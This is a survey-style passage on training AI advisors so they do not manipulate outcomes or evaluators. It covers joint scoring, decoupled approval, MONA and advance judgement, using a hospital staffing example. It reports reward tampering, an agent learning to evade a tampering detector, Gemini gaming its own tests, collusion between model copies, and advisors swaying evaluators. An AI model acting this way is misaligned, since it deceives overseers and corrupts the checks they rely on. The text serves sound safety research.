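Whether a trained advisor exploits its influence depends on the training method. If each update only adjusts the forecast towards the outcome that occurred, the advisor moves towards a fixed point, where the forecast matches the outcome it helps produce. A forecaster trained on published company profits would do the same. These updates don't take into account whether a different forecast would have led to an outcome that was easier to predict.

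Oesterheld and colleagues find the same tendency in several settings:

- Ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes moves towards fixed points, under suitable conditions.
- "No-regret" learning compares the advisor's score with what the best forecaster would have scored on the same outcomes. An advisor's average regret vanishes exactly when its average forecasting error does.
- In a prediction market, traders too small to move the overall forecast do best by predicting accurately. If every trader is small, the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point.

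These methods don't aim for any particular fixed point, but the one they reach depends on somebody's starting forecast. In the bank example, repeated updating from 50% leads down to 10%, while starting from 65% leads up to 90%. Heitzig proposes reporting a range, but if the chance of a run is 8% when nobody publishes a forecast, the basic method gives a range of 8% to 10%, which leaves out the other self-fulfilling values. Heitzig offers a variant that includes them all, but a range of 8% to 90% is little help to a depositor.

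Other kinds of training restore the incentive to change the outcome. Policy-gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, make high-scoring forecasts more likely, even when part of the score came from changing the outcome. Searching over training settings and keeping the best-scoring models does the same indirectly. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) adds that a model might learn by itself to search for high-scoring forecasts, or might learn only from historical data and start exploiting its influence once it has some.

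*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes changing the score to estimate the gap between the forecast and the probability the forecast brings about. For a yes-or-no result, two independent trials are enough. If two wards try the plan after the same published forecast *r*, with results *x*₁ and *x*₂, the penalty (*r* − *x*₁)(*r* − *x*₂) averages only the squared gap. The honest forecast of 0.5 now has an expected penalty of zero, and the extremes have 0.01. But if the trials are not independent, for example because a flu outbreak can ruin both at once, the advisor again gains by making the result predictable.

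### Forecasts for each possible response

In some cases, no forecast can come true. Hudson imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast above 70% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or below leaves it at 90%. Gradient training would push the forecast back and forth across the threshold. An advisor that could find the best-scoring forecast would give exactly 70%, for an expected penalty of 0.13, and the patients would not get the extra care because their forecast was not above the threshold.

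The obvious remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without. Both can be correct if the forecasts affect the patient only through the choice of treatment. But a single advisor could then get the better option rejected, as it did with plan A, by claiming that the extra care would raise the risk above 90%.

### Subtracting the rival's score

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two advisors and pay each one its own score minus its rival's, or minus the average of the others' scores if there are more than two. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) lists this kind of competition, along with decision scoring rules and stand-in signals, as a way to keep forecasts informative when they are used to choose the action.

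Write *p* for the true chance that the chosen plan succeeds, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the two forecasts. Under the squared-error penalty, the first advisor's expected pay is

(*r*₂ − *p*)² − (*r*₁ − *p*)²

The uncertainty term *p*(1 − *p*) cancels because it lowers both advisors' scores equally. If the rival is honest, the first advisor can earn at most zero, whichever plan the managers choose.

In the hospital example, plans A and B had chances of success of 0.6 and 0.1, and an advisor with no rival gained by reporting 0.05 for A. The table shows what happens when the advisor has an honest rival.

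| First advisor's report | Plan the managers try | Own penalty | Rival's penalty | Net pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| A at 0.05, and the managers believe it | B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| A at 0.05, and the managers believe the rival | A | 0.5425 | 0.24 | −0.3025 |

Steering the managers gains nothing even when it works, and costs the advisor 0.3025 when it doesn't.

The subtraction can also fix the problem in the single-plan example. Suppose the managers publish the first advisor's forecast, and a second advisor then makes a sealed forecast of what will happen. If the second advisor is accurate, the first loses 0.01 by forecasting either extreme and nothing by forecasting 0.5.

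Both advisors might lie, so Hudson can't assume an honest rival and instead looks at equilibria, situations in which no advisor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. The main theorem covers two or more advisors who all know the true probabilities, and a principal who judges each plan by the most favourable forecast any advisor gives it. In every equilibrium, the principal chooses the plan she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and every advisor forecasts that plan honestly. Forecasting all the plans honestly is always an equilibrium, though there may be others.

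The proof works by showing that when both advisors tell the same lie, one can always gain by telling the truth instead. If both report 0.05 for plan A when the true figure is 0.6, either can report 0.6, get A tried and gain 0.3025 from the other. If both report 0.9 for plan B when the true figure is 0.1, either can report 0.1 and gain 0.64, because the other's 0.9 still gets B tried.

Lies about rejected plans carry no automatic penalty, but big ones are risky. If plan B had a 0.55 chance of success and an advisor forecast less than 0.5, its rival could forecast just over 0.6, get B tried, and still be closer to the truth.

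Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum score can give the guarantee for every set of preferences the principal might have. Such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

The guarantee covers only the choices the managers list. In Hudson's example, a diner asks about restaurants but not dishes, so the advisors can still influence what the diner orders. More specific options make the list very long, but the managers can repeatedly split it in half and ask which half leads to the better result. For 1,000 staffing plans, this takes about ten comparisons.

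### When the advisors disagree

In an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) describes an "optimistic" rule that judges each plan by its most favourable forecast. This prevents one pessimistic advisor from getting a good plan rejected. It also requires managers to ignore the more worrying of two forecasts every time, which Hudson acknowledges may be hard to commit to. And if forecasts for 20 plans are honest but noisy, the plan with the highest forecast is likely to be one that an advisor has overrated.

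Averaging the forecasts uses all the information, and Hudson proves that it gives the same guarantee for two advisors, provided the managers' preferences meet a standard consistency condition that anyone maximizing expected benefit satisfies. With three advisors, the guarantee can fail. Suppose plan B has a 0.55 chance of success, and two advisors forecast zero for plan A. The third can raise A's average only to 0.33 and lower B's only to 0.37, so it can't get the managers to try A. The guarantee holds again if advisors can work together to expose a lie, or if the managers occasionally leave a randomly chosen advisor out of the average.

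Under a disagreement-seeking rule, the managers try a plan on which the forecasts differ whenever there is one, and otherwise choose the plan with the best forecast. Honesty about every plan is then the only equilibrium, and since honest advisors agree, the managers choose the best plan. But the slightest noise can make the rule fail. Forecasts of 0.100 and 0.101 for plan B would be enough to make the managers try it, whereas small errors under the optimistic and averaging rules still lead to a nearly best choice.

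To get honest forecasts about more than the winning plan, the managers can choose at random among the plans they find acceptable. With a single advisor, they had to give even dangerous plans some chance of being tried. Under the optimistic rule, a rival can profit by contradicting another advisor's false warning of disaster, so the managers can give dangerous plans no chance and still get honest forecasts for the rest.

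### Training against a copy

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The principal usually picked the actions that looked best but gave every action some chance. Hudson deliberately let the model improve its score during training by influencing the principal's choice.

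One version of joint scoring trained the model against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts, so the score was always zero. The model could still learn, because each update depended on how the score would change if only the model's forecast moved. The other version randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model.

With ordinary scoring, the model became the most accurate of the three on the actions the principal took, because it steered her towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's benefit levelled off. Under both versions of joint scoring, accuracy and benefit kept rising, and the differences from ordinary scoring were statistically significant.

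In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. Joint scoring with two different forecasts removed the habit faster and more completely than removing the reward for steering, and the difference was again statistically significant. Using the frozen copy worked about as well as removing the reward. The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used more than two advisors, or let the principal choose only among the better half of the actions.

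This is good evidence that the incentive works as the theory predicts. However, the models output only probabilities, so they could not persuade anyone with words or negotiate with each other.

### Collusion and unequal knowledge

Two advisors that care only about their scores can't gain by colluding, since whatever one wins the other loses. Collusion becomes a danger when they share a motive besides their scores. Suppose both get a small benefit when the managers try plan B. If both report 0.05 for plan A, each scores zero, the same as if both had been honest, and also gets the benefit. A single advisor telling the same lie under the weighted random draw would lose 0.3025. Joint scoring penalizes the lie only if the other advisor reports more accurately.

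Copies of one model are the most likely to keep such a pact, because they have the same goals and each can guess what the other will do. A copy that expects its twin to match every forecast it makes will expect a score of zero whatever it says, so it has no incentive to be honest. Training against a frozen copy makes a pact harder to learn, because it rewards the model for departing from a shared lie, but it can't guarantee how two copies will reason once they are in use.

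Using models from different developers makes shared motives less likely, but those models will have different information, and the theorem assumes they have the same information. Suppose the rival wrongly gives plan A a 0.5 chance and plan B a 0.55 chance, while the first advisor has the correct figures, 0.6 and 0.1. If the first advisor reports both honestly, the managers try A and it earns 0.01. If it reports 0.5 for A but still reports 0.1 for B, the optimistic rule leads the managers to follow the rival's mistaken forecast and try B, and the first advisor earns 0.2025.

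The gain from steering is limited by how wrong the rival is. If the rival's forecasts are always within five percentage points of the truth, an advisor can gain at most 0.0025 by steering, though even that could tempt an advisor with nothing else at stake. Hudson regards unequal knowledge as an open problem, but a less worrying one when both forecasts come from the same model, and points out that the slightly different forecasts in the experiments did not lead to dishonesty. However, those differences came from random noise, not from one advisor knowing an important fact that the other didn't. The managers could let the advisors see each other's forecasts and revise them before the decision, but an advisor with private knowledge would then have a reason to hold it back until the last round.

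## Judging a plan before anyone acts on it

Scoring a forecast about a plan usually requires waiting until somebody carries out the plan. Developers of language models mostly score the output immediately instead, as Goel and colleagues did with research plans. The hospital's evaluator would score each staffing plan before the managers met to discuss it, and later events would not affect the reward.

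Researchers use the term "approval" for a score that estimates, before anyone has seen the results, how useful a proposed step will be. The advisor receives this score before the managers decide whether to adopt the plan, so it gains nothing by persuading them. But the evaluator has to predict the results without seeing them.

### Scoring one action while taking another

Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. At each step, such an agent takes the action its supervisor would rate highest, and leaves it to the supervisor to think about the long run. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent instead tries to maximize its total reward over time.

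In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind built training algorithms on this idea. They were concerned about tampering, where an agent changes its feedback instead of earning good feedback. An assistant trained on user satisfaction, for example, might gradually make its users easier to satisfy.

One protection is for the agent to describe every action to a supervisor, who scores it before the agent takes it. An action can't corrupt a score that already exists. But somebody has to be on hand at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the waiting:

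1. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, the set of probabilities with which it picks each action. It will carry out one of them, *a*, and ask about the other, *k*.
2. It carries out *a*, which may tamper with the feedback.
3. The supervisor gives *k* a score of δ(*k*). The agent receives δ(*k*) + *c*, where *c* is any distortion that *a* has caused.
4. Training adjusts the probability of *k* according to the score received. It ignores *a*.

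Suppose an agent can either do a useful job, which deserves a score of 5, or press a button, which deserves 1 but adds 10 to the next score. If the supervisor always scores the action the agent has just taken, the job gets 5 and the button press gets 11. Suppose instead that the agent draws one action to carry out and separately draws another for the supervisor to score. If it presses the button half the time, this adds an average of 5 to every score, whichever action is being scored, so the job averages 10 and the button press averages 6. The job averages 4 more than the button press however often the agent presses the button, so training makes the agent press it less.

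The general argument takes one line. Write π(*k*) for the probability of choosing *k*, and ∇ for the change that training makes to the model's parameters. The average update is

E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*)]

The last term splits into a product because the agent draws *a* and *k* independently. The second factor is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so any changes to them sum to zero. The distortion therefore doesn't change how the agent learns on average.

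The proof assumes that tampering shifts the scores of all queries equally, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise the scores of queries about themselves. In the hospital, decoupling would mean drafting two plans for the same problem, one for the managers to read and one for the evaluator to score. If the managers' plan puts everyone in a good mood, the evaluator scores all plans equally higher. If it persuades the evaluator to favor twelve-hour night shifts, only plans with those shifts score higher, and the proof no longer applies.

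In the experiment, an agent in a 3D game collected small apples worth 1 each and could unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks in the same world, so the agent could change its score by moving a block. The approval came from a network that had learned the game from rewards nobody could tamper with, and it included no deliberate penalty for tampering.

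| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Tamper-proof rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval did most of the work even without decoupling. That agent never went looking for a block to move, because training gave it no credit for later rewards, but it did tamper when it came across a block on its way to an apple. Decoupling brought tampering down to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. (These are the figures for one family of learning algorithms. With another, Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.)

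The detector's results suggest that catching tampering is a risky substitute for removing the incentive to tamper. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### One step of optimization, many steps of foresight

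In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind researchers applied approval-based training to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", meaning that training optimizes only one step ahead while the evaluator looks as far ahead as she can.

The method targets multi-step reward hacks, which Farquhar and colleagues define as undesired strategies that earn a high total reward and in which at least two steps are each necessary. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to.

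Suppose the agent is choosing its action at step *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the reward for that step. There are three possible objectives:

- **Ordinary reinforcement learning** maximizes the expected value of *r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …, up to the end of the episode. The discount γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less.
- **One-step optimization** maximizes *r*ᵢ alone, which is the same as setting γ to zero.
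- **MONA** maximizes *r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ, where *A*ᵢ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects.

Suppose the hospital's advisor first proposes a way to measure the success of new shifts, and later proposes a plan that will be scored by that measure. With invented figures and no discount:

| Proposed measure | Approval of the measure | Reward for the later plan | Ordinary total | What MONA counts at the first step |
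|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick leave over six months | 1.0 | 5 | 6.0 | **1.0** |
| Staff forms returned on time | 0.8 | 10 | **10.8** | 0.8 |

In ordinary training, the advisor learns to propose the silly measure, because a plan can score a full 10 on it without helping anyone. Under MONA, that score has no influence on the choice of measure. The evaluator only has to find sick leave slightly more informative than the silly measure, even if she hasn't spotted the trick.

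The theorem about MONA uses the path test for control incentives from *Agent Incentives*, which looks for a path of arrows from the agent's action, through a variable, to its reward. In ordinary training, the action affects the current state, each state affects the next, and every state affects a reward that counts, so the agent can have a control incentive on every state and reward until the end of the episode. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count. No arrow leads from later states to either of them, so the agent has a control incentive only on its immediate state and those two rewards.

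MONA removes an advisor's incentive to influence what happens after it gives its plan, including the managers' decision, as long as the evaluator scores the plan without waiting to see what they do. The advisor may still gain by swaying the evaluator, because its reward depends on her approval.

The change to the training code is small. The developers let the model work through whole episodes as usual, split each record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run the ordinary update on those steps.

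### Writing easy tests

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve short programming problems in Python. It first wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then wrote a program. A second, frozen copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness and validity but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was the share of the model's tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems to learn much.

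Both training methods used the same scores. They differed only in whether the reward for the program also influenced how the model learned to write tests.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both models were writing better programs, but the ordinary model's tests had started to narrow. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of every word, almost all the ordinary model's tests used single words, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant.

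Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training got a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests the model had never seen. The MONA models improved steadily and simply sorted the list. In a second language-model experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training discovered a multi-step trick, and MONA again avoided it.

This is a clean demonstration because the evaluator was equally unable to detect the trick in both cases. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the model could still have cheated within a single step, by writing a program at the second step that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA does not prevent this, because the trick and its reward belong to the same step.

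### Blocking the camera

The other experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer tricks and finer control over the approval. An agent moved around a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole. It earned 1 for every box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every move. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected one going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first.

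To set the approval, the researchers calculated the long-run value of each situation for an agent that behaved as intended. When approval had this perfect foresight, the agent that optimized over one step pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that optimized over enough steps learned to block the camera.

Next, the researchers added random noise to the approval. The noisier it was, the further ahead the agent had to optimize to do the job reliably. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning horizon at which the agent usually did the job without blocking the camera. So a fairly inaccurate evaluator can still be useful if the developers can find the right horizon. In a real task, they may not be able to tell the right horizon from one that only looks right, because a successful trick also earns a high score.

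When the noise in the approval was very large, with a standard deviation of 0.9 (nearly the value of a box), MONA was worse at avoiding the trick than it was with no approval at all. But without approval, a one-step agent didn't learn to do the job.

The researchers also checked that MONA wasn't just keeping agents from discovering the trick. They started with a neural network that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed the habit in about the time it took to learn the task from scratch.

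### Plans the evaluator can't appreciate

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible behaviour if the approval equals the value of the best possible continuation. If the approval equals the value of an expert's continuation, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because the agent may find a step that the expert wouldn't have thought of but would recognise as an improvement.

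An AI advisor trained on judgments of its plans can't learn a step whose value nobody recognises in advance. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder until they saw how the game turned out. An AI could learn through ordinary training that the move led to wins, but an evaluator scoring it in advance would have marked it down.

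The hospital could miss out on plan A if the evaluator underrates it. The plan is worth 10, but suppose the evaluator doesn't see how its new handovers would prevent mistakes, and gives it 3 and plan B 4. The advisor then learns to propose B, as it did when it was paid for results.

Farquhar and colleagues allow the advisor to explain a plan before the evaluator scores it. The evaluator would then accept some good plans that it would have rejected from a description alone. But the researchers warn that explanations also make single-step tricks more likely, since the advisor can learn to write whatever gets a higher score.

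The size of a step matters too. If the advisor submits a staffing plan for the whole hospital, the plan is one step, and MONA does not prevent a trick spread across its 60 pages. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the evaluator can judge accurately. The hospital might ask for the measure of success first, then a rota for one ward, and then the arrangements for the rest of the hospital.

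Go has an exact score, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the score is imperfect, a baffling plan that earns a high reward may be brilliant, or it may exploit a flaw in the scoring. "MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" (2025) didn't recommend the MONA method for the AI systems of the day, because developers could usually detect and correct their reward hacking. It made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable.

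### How good is advance judgement?

Paying an AI advisor for the quality of its plans works only if an evaluator can tell good plans from bad ones on paper. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence about research plans. It tested whether AI models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nearly all the other models had scores that guessing could explain, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

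Even the human figure of 77% overstates how well people judge proposals, because the 92 pairs were chosen to be clear cases. Ten researchers had scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about both after discussing them with a colleague. Before discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another about proposals for the same question only 53% of the time.

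The estimate is rough because in many pairs no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores sampled from different people. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The models' results have error bars of about 10 percentage points either way, too wide to rank the models with much confidence.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the human researchers nor Fable 5 had enough basis for their judgments, because the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The 10-minute figure is right, since the researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 in discussion for every 15 proposals. Fable 5 did improve with more effort, from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. That suggests 60% isn't the upper limit, though 10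 minutes may be more than a busy evaluator would spend on each of the thousands of plans that training requires.

A more basic limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. When Si and colleagues paid researchers to carry out ideas, the scores the ideas received beforehand were only weakly related to their scores afterwards. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, but its labels are also reviewers' opinions.

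*TastyBench* uses the rate at which a paper attracts citations as a measure of the project's worth. Near-frontier models at the time were poor at predicting, from summaries, which of two papers would attract citations faster. The researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure, so a model could fail this test and still have good judgement.

Models look much stronger when they can try things out. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave them eight open-ended machine-learning problems and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to do equally well (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In a 2026 project at Anthropic, AI agents proposed ways to correct faults in other models, trained the target model for about half an hour and checked the result on safety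 benchmarks. The agents didn't need to guess well, because a bad guess set them back only half an hour.

The tasks and models differ too much to attribute the whole gap to foresight. Still, an evaluator who must judge in advance gives up the part of research that current models do best. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) also found a split within planning. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

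### What a 60% evaluator teaches

A weak evaluator can still train a good advisor if her mistakes are random. Suppose she compares two plans and gives a reward of 1 to the one she prefers and 0 to the other. If she is right 60% of the time, the better plan gets 0.6 on average and the worse one 0.4, an advantage of 0.2. If she is right 77% of the time, the advantage is 0.54. Random mistakes average out over thousands of comparisons, so even the weaker evaluator teaches the advisor to write better plans, only more slowly.

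Consistent mistakes don't average out. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 gave proposals too much credit for answering the question that had prompted them, even though the instructions said not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, models did 17 percentage points better on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had answered the same question. An advisor trained by such an evaluator would learn to echo the managers' request, and more training would strengthen the habit.

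Extra evaluators help less when they make the same mistakes. If 25 evaluators are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right about 85% of the time. Twenty-five copies of one model would mostly share the same mistakes, so their majority vote would be right less often.

### Helping the evaluator see further

Discussion is the easiest aid to provide, but it gave only limited help to the researchers who produced the labels for *TASTE*. Among those who felt strongly confident, agreement with colleagues outside the discussion was 59% beforehand and 68% afterwards. Overall, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. Discussion didn't make people better judges in general. Its main benefit seems to have been showing which judgements to trust, and those were fewer than one in five. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody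 had misread the proposal.

The hospital could reward the advisor only when its evaluators are confident after discussing a plan. Unusual plans would then rarely earn a reward, so the advisor would learn little about how to make them good.

AI systems can take part in the discussion. Uesato and colleagues mention amplification, in which the model helps its supervisor during training, and debate, in which models argue against each other and a person judges. In a debate, a rival model has an incentive to point out that plan A could cause a dispute with the night staff, which the advisor might leave out. But the evaluator then hears more arguments from systems that are rewarded for persuading her.

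The evaluator could also hand the judgement to someone with better foresight, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest a research team or a prediction market. The advisor could then earn approval for any plan that they understand, even if the evaluator doesn't. But traders in a prediction market are paid to predict the official score. If plan C would cut recorded sick leave by frightening nurses into working while ill, well-informed traders would bet on its success. The evaluator would see a high price and reward the plan without learning why the price was high.

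Simulation reduces the need for foresight. The hospital could test every proposed rota in a computer model of its wards, with realistic admissions and absences. Each plan gets a result whether or not the managers like it, so the advisor has no reason to persuade them. But if the model doesn't account for nurses resigning, the advisor may learn to propose rotas that would drive them to resign.

The advisor's incentives also depend on who makes the later decisions in the simulation. If the evaluator makes them, she will avoid most tricks she wouldn't think of, but the advisor gains by nudging her towards one without her noticing. If the advisor makes them, a perfect simulator brings back all the incentives of ordinary training. An imperfect one at least gives the advisor no reason to exploit features of the real hospital that the simulator leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues consider this better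 than nothing, though it gives up most of what MONA was meant to achieve. At the far end of their scale, the evaluator waits for the real outcome, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Backtests use decisions whose results are already known. The hospital could collect 40 shift reorganisations from other hospitals, hide the results from its evaluator, and ask her which ones worked. Nothing the advisor writes can change those results, and the hospital can learn how far to trust the evaluator before it uses her scores for training. If she consistently underrates plans that disrupt old routines, the hospital can detect and correct for that.

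The evaluator mustn't already know the answers, which is a problem for a language model that has read much of the internet. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *IdeaTaste* by cutting off the literature at 2025. They had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from that literature and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the research communities in broad direction but fell far behind in their concrete approaches and expected success. This tests the proposer rather than the evaluator, and it gives credit for resembling what people did next, so a better idea that nobody had in 2026 would score lower.

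Past records show outcomes only for plans that were adopted, a problem known as selective labels. If hospitals have always turned down a certain kind of plan, no record could show the evaluator that she undervalues it.

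## When the advice sways its own evaluator

Even a skilled evaluator usually has to judge a plan from what the advisor has written. If the advisor's reward depends on her score, it has the same reason to persuade her as an advisor rewarded for adoption has to persuade the hospital's managers. The main objection to rewarding judged quality is that it may only shift the incentive to persuade from the managers to the evaluator. MONA, for example, does not remove this incentive.

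Rewarding the advisor for a plan's score instead of its adoption achieves little when the same people score the plan and decide whether to adopt it. Suppose the managers score plan A themselves before they decide, and the higher they score a plan, the more often they adopt it. A message that hides the risk of a dispute with the night staff then raises the score from 10 to 13 and makes adoption more likely. The reward formula no longer includes the decision, but the score and the decision both depend on the managers' impression of the plan, so the advisor still gains by misleading them. The change does still help the managers. If they rate plan A at 10 but turn it down because they dislike upsetting old routines, the advisor still receives 10, so it gains nothing by pestering them after they have scored the plan.

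A separate evaluator offers more protection, because the hospital can control what she sees. A message to the managers affects the advisor's reward only if it reaches her. She can spend a week on a plan that the managers have to decide on in one meeting, and she can consult the ward records instead of the advisor's summary. But if the advisor sways her, the managers may mistake her high score for independent support for the plan.

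### Who writes the answer key

Della Penna's principle that a report must not write its own answer key leads to a design rule called settlement factorisation. The answer key is the label, the finding against which the principal scores the report, such as "sick leave fell within six months". The report may influence the decision, but once the decision, the other advisors' reports and the outside evidence are fixed, changing an advisor's own report must not change its label.

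In Della Penna's example, a company chooses a provider to migrate a computer system. The company uses every provider's report to choose, including the winner's, but then pays the winner according to evidence from elsewhere, such as hidden tests, records of the work and later audits. Using separate AI models to decide and evaluate doesn't satisfy the rule if the evaluator reads the winner's report or a summary the winner wrote.

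Real evaluators leak a little, and Della Penna's condition for honest advice makes an exact allowance for this. It depends on four quantities:

- The margin is the least that an advisor would lose in expected pay by giving dishonest advice, if a clean label decided the pay.
- Label sensitivity, *L*, is the most that the pay can change when the label changes. If the pay always lies between 0 and 1, *L* is at most 1.
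- Leakage, ε, is the largest gap between the real evaluator's chance of reaching some finding and the clean procedure's chance of reaching it. If the clean procedure would pass a plan 50% of the time and the evaluator passes it 53% of the time, the leakage is 0.03.
- Outside interest, *D*, is the most that the advisor could gain, apart from its score, by swaying the decision.

Honesty is the advisor's best choice whenever

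margin > *D* + 2*L*ε

Leakage counts twice because it can lower the pay for honest advice and raise the pay for dishonest advice at the same time. Suppose an advisor earns 1 for correctly predicting whether a plan will pass, and a clean procedure would pass half of all plans, so both predictions earn the same on average. The real evaluator is lenient and passes 54.5%. Predicting a pass now earns 0.545 on average and predicting a failure earns 0.455. The difference is 0.09, twice the leakage of 0.045. The advisor gains by pandering to a bias the evaluator already had, without manipulating anyone.

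### What higher pay can buy

In this example, the margin is 0.10, *L* is 1 and the outside interest is 0.02. Multiplying the pay by ten multiplies the margin and *L* by ten but does not change the outside interest. The table shows *D* + 2*L*ε, in bold where the margin exceeds it.

| Leakage | Normal pay (margin 0.10) | Ten times the pay (margin 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | **0.08** | **0.62** |
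| 0.045 | 0.11 | **0.92** |
| 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.22 |

With leakage of 0.03, honest advice is safe. With 0.045, leakage uses up 0.09 of the margin, and the remaining 0.01 is too small to outweigh the outside interest of 0.02. More than doubling the pay fixes this. With 0.06, leakage uses up 0.12, which is more than the whole margin, and raising the pay doesn't help because both grow in proportion to it. Higher pay can therefore outweigh an advisor's interest in the decision only when leakage is smaller than the margin.

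An advisor won't necessarily lie when the condition fails, but nothing guarantees its honesty any more. Higher pay can help in some cases, but only if the advisor's outside interest stays the same. Della Penna gives the example of a vendor whose contract grows with the institution's budget, so its interest in winning grows along with its pay.

### Keeping the report out of the label

The most direct remedy is to build the label without the advisor's report. A rain gauge provides such a label for the farmer's advisor. Where no such instrument exists, other advisors can supply the label. Suppose 21 advisors observe the same fact, and each is independently right 70% of the time. If their pay, between 0 and 1, depends on the group's majority decision and how it turns out, one report changes the majority so rarely that lying lowers an advisor's expected pay by at most 0.03. If each advisor instead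 earns 1 for matching the majority of the other 20, lying lowers its expected pay by about 0.37. This method works only if the advisors neither collude nor share the same mistakes.

An evaluator of plans faces an extra difficulty, because she has to know what the plan is. Della Penna would first convert each report into an official record of its claims, forecasts, milestones and sources. People could still read the persuasive passages, but these wouldn't count as evidence.

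Another remedy is to audit at random. In the worked example, leakage has to be below (0.10 − 0.02)/2 = 0.04. If the hospital uses the clean procedure for a random share *p* of the plans, leakage falls from ε to (1 − *p*)ε. An evaluator with leakage of 0.06 becomes safe if the hospital audits more than a third of her scores, and one with leakage of 0.045 if it audits more than a ninth. If a clean evaluation costs £3,000 and an ordinary one £30, auditing a third of the plans brings the average cost to £1,020 per plan. Reducing leakage only to 0.05 gives no guarantee, because that is still above the limit. As with erasure, the advisor must be unable to predict or influence which plans the hospital picks.

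The hospital could also limit how far any one report can move the evaluator. Della Penna uses differential privacy, a tool from data protection, which here means that swapping one report for another can change the probability of any finding by no more than a fixed factor. To guarantee leakage below 0.04, that factor must be less than about 1.04. Designers can achieve this by adding random noise to the scores, but noise also shrinks the margin. If the hospital replaced half its labels with coin flips, leakage would halve, but so would the amount that an advisor paid for matching the label would lose by lying. The noise therefore has to reduce the report's influence by a larger proportion than it weakens the evidence.

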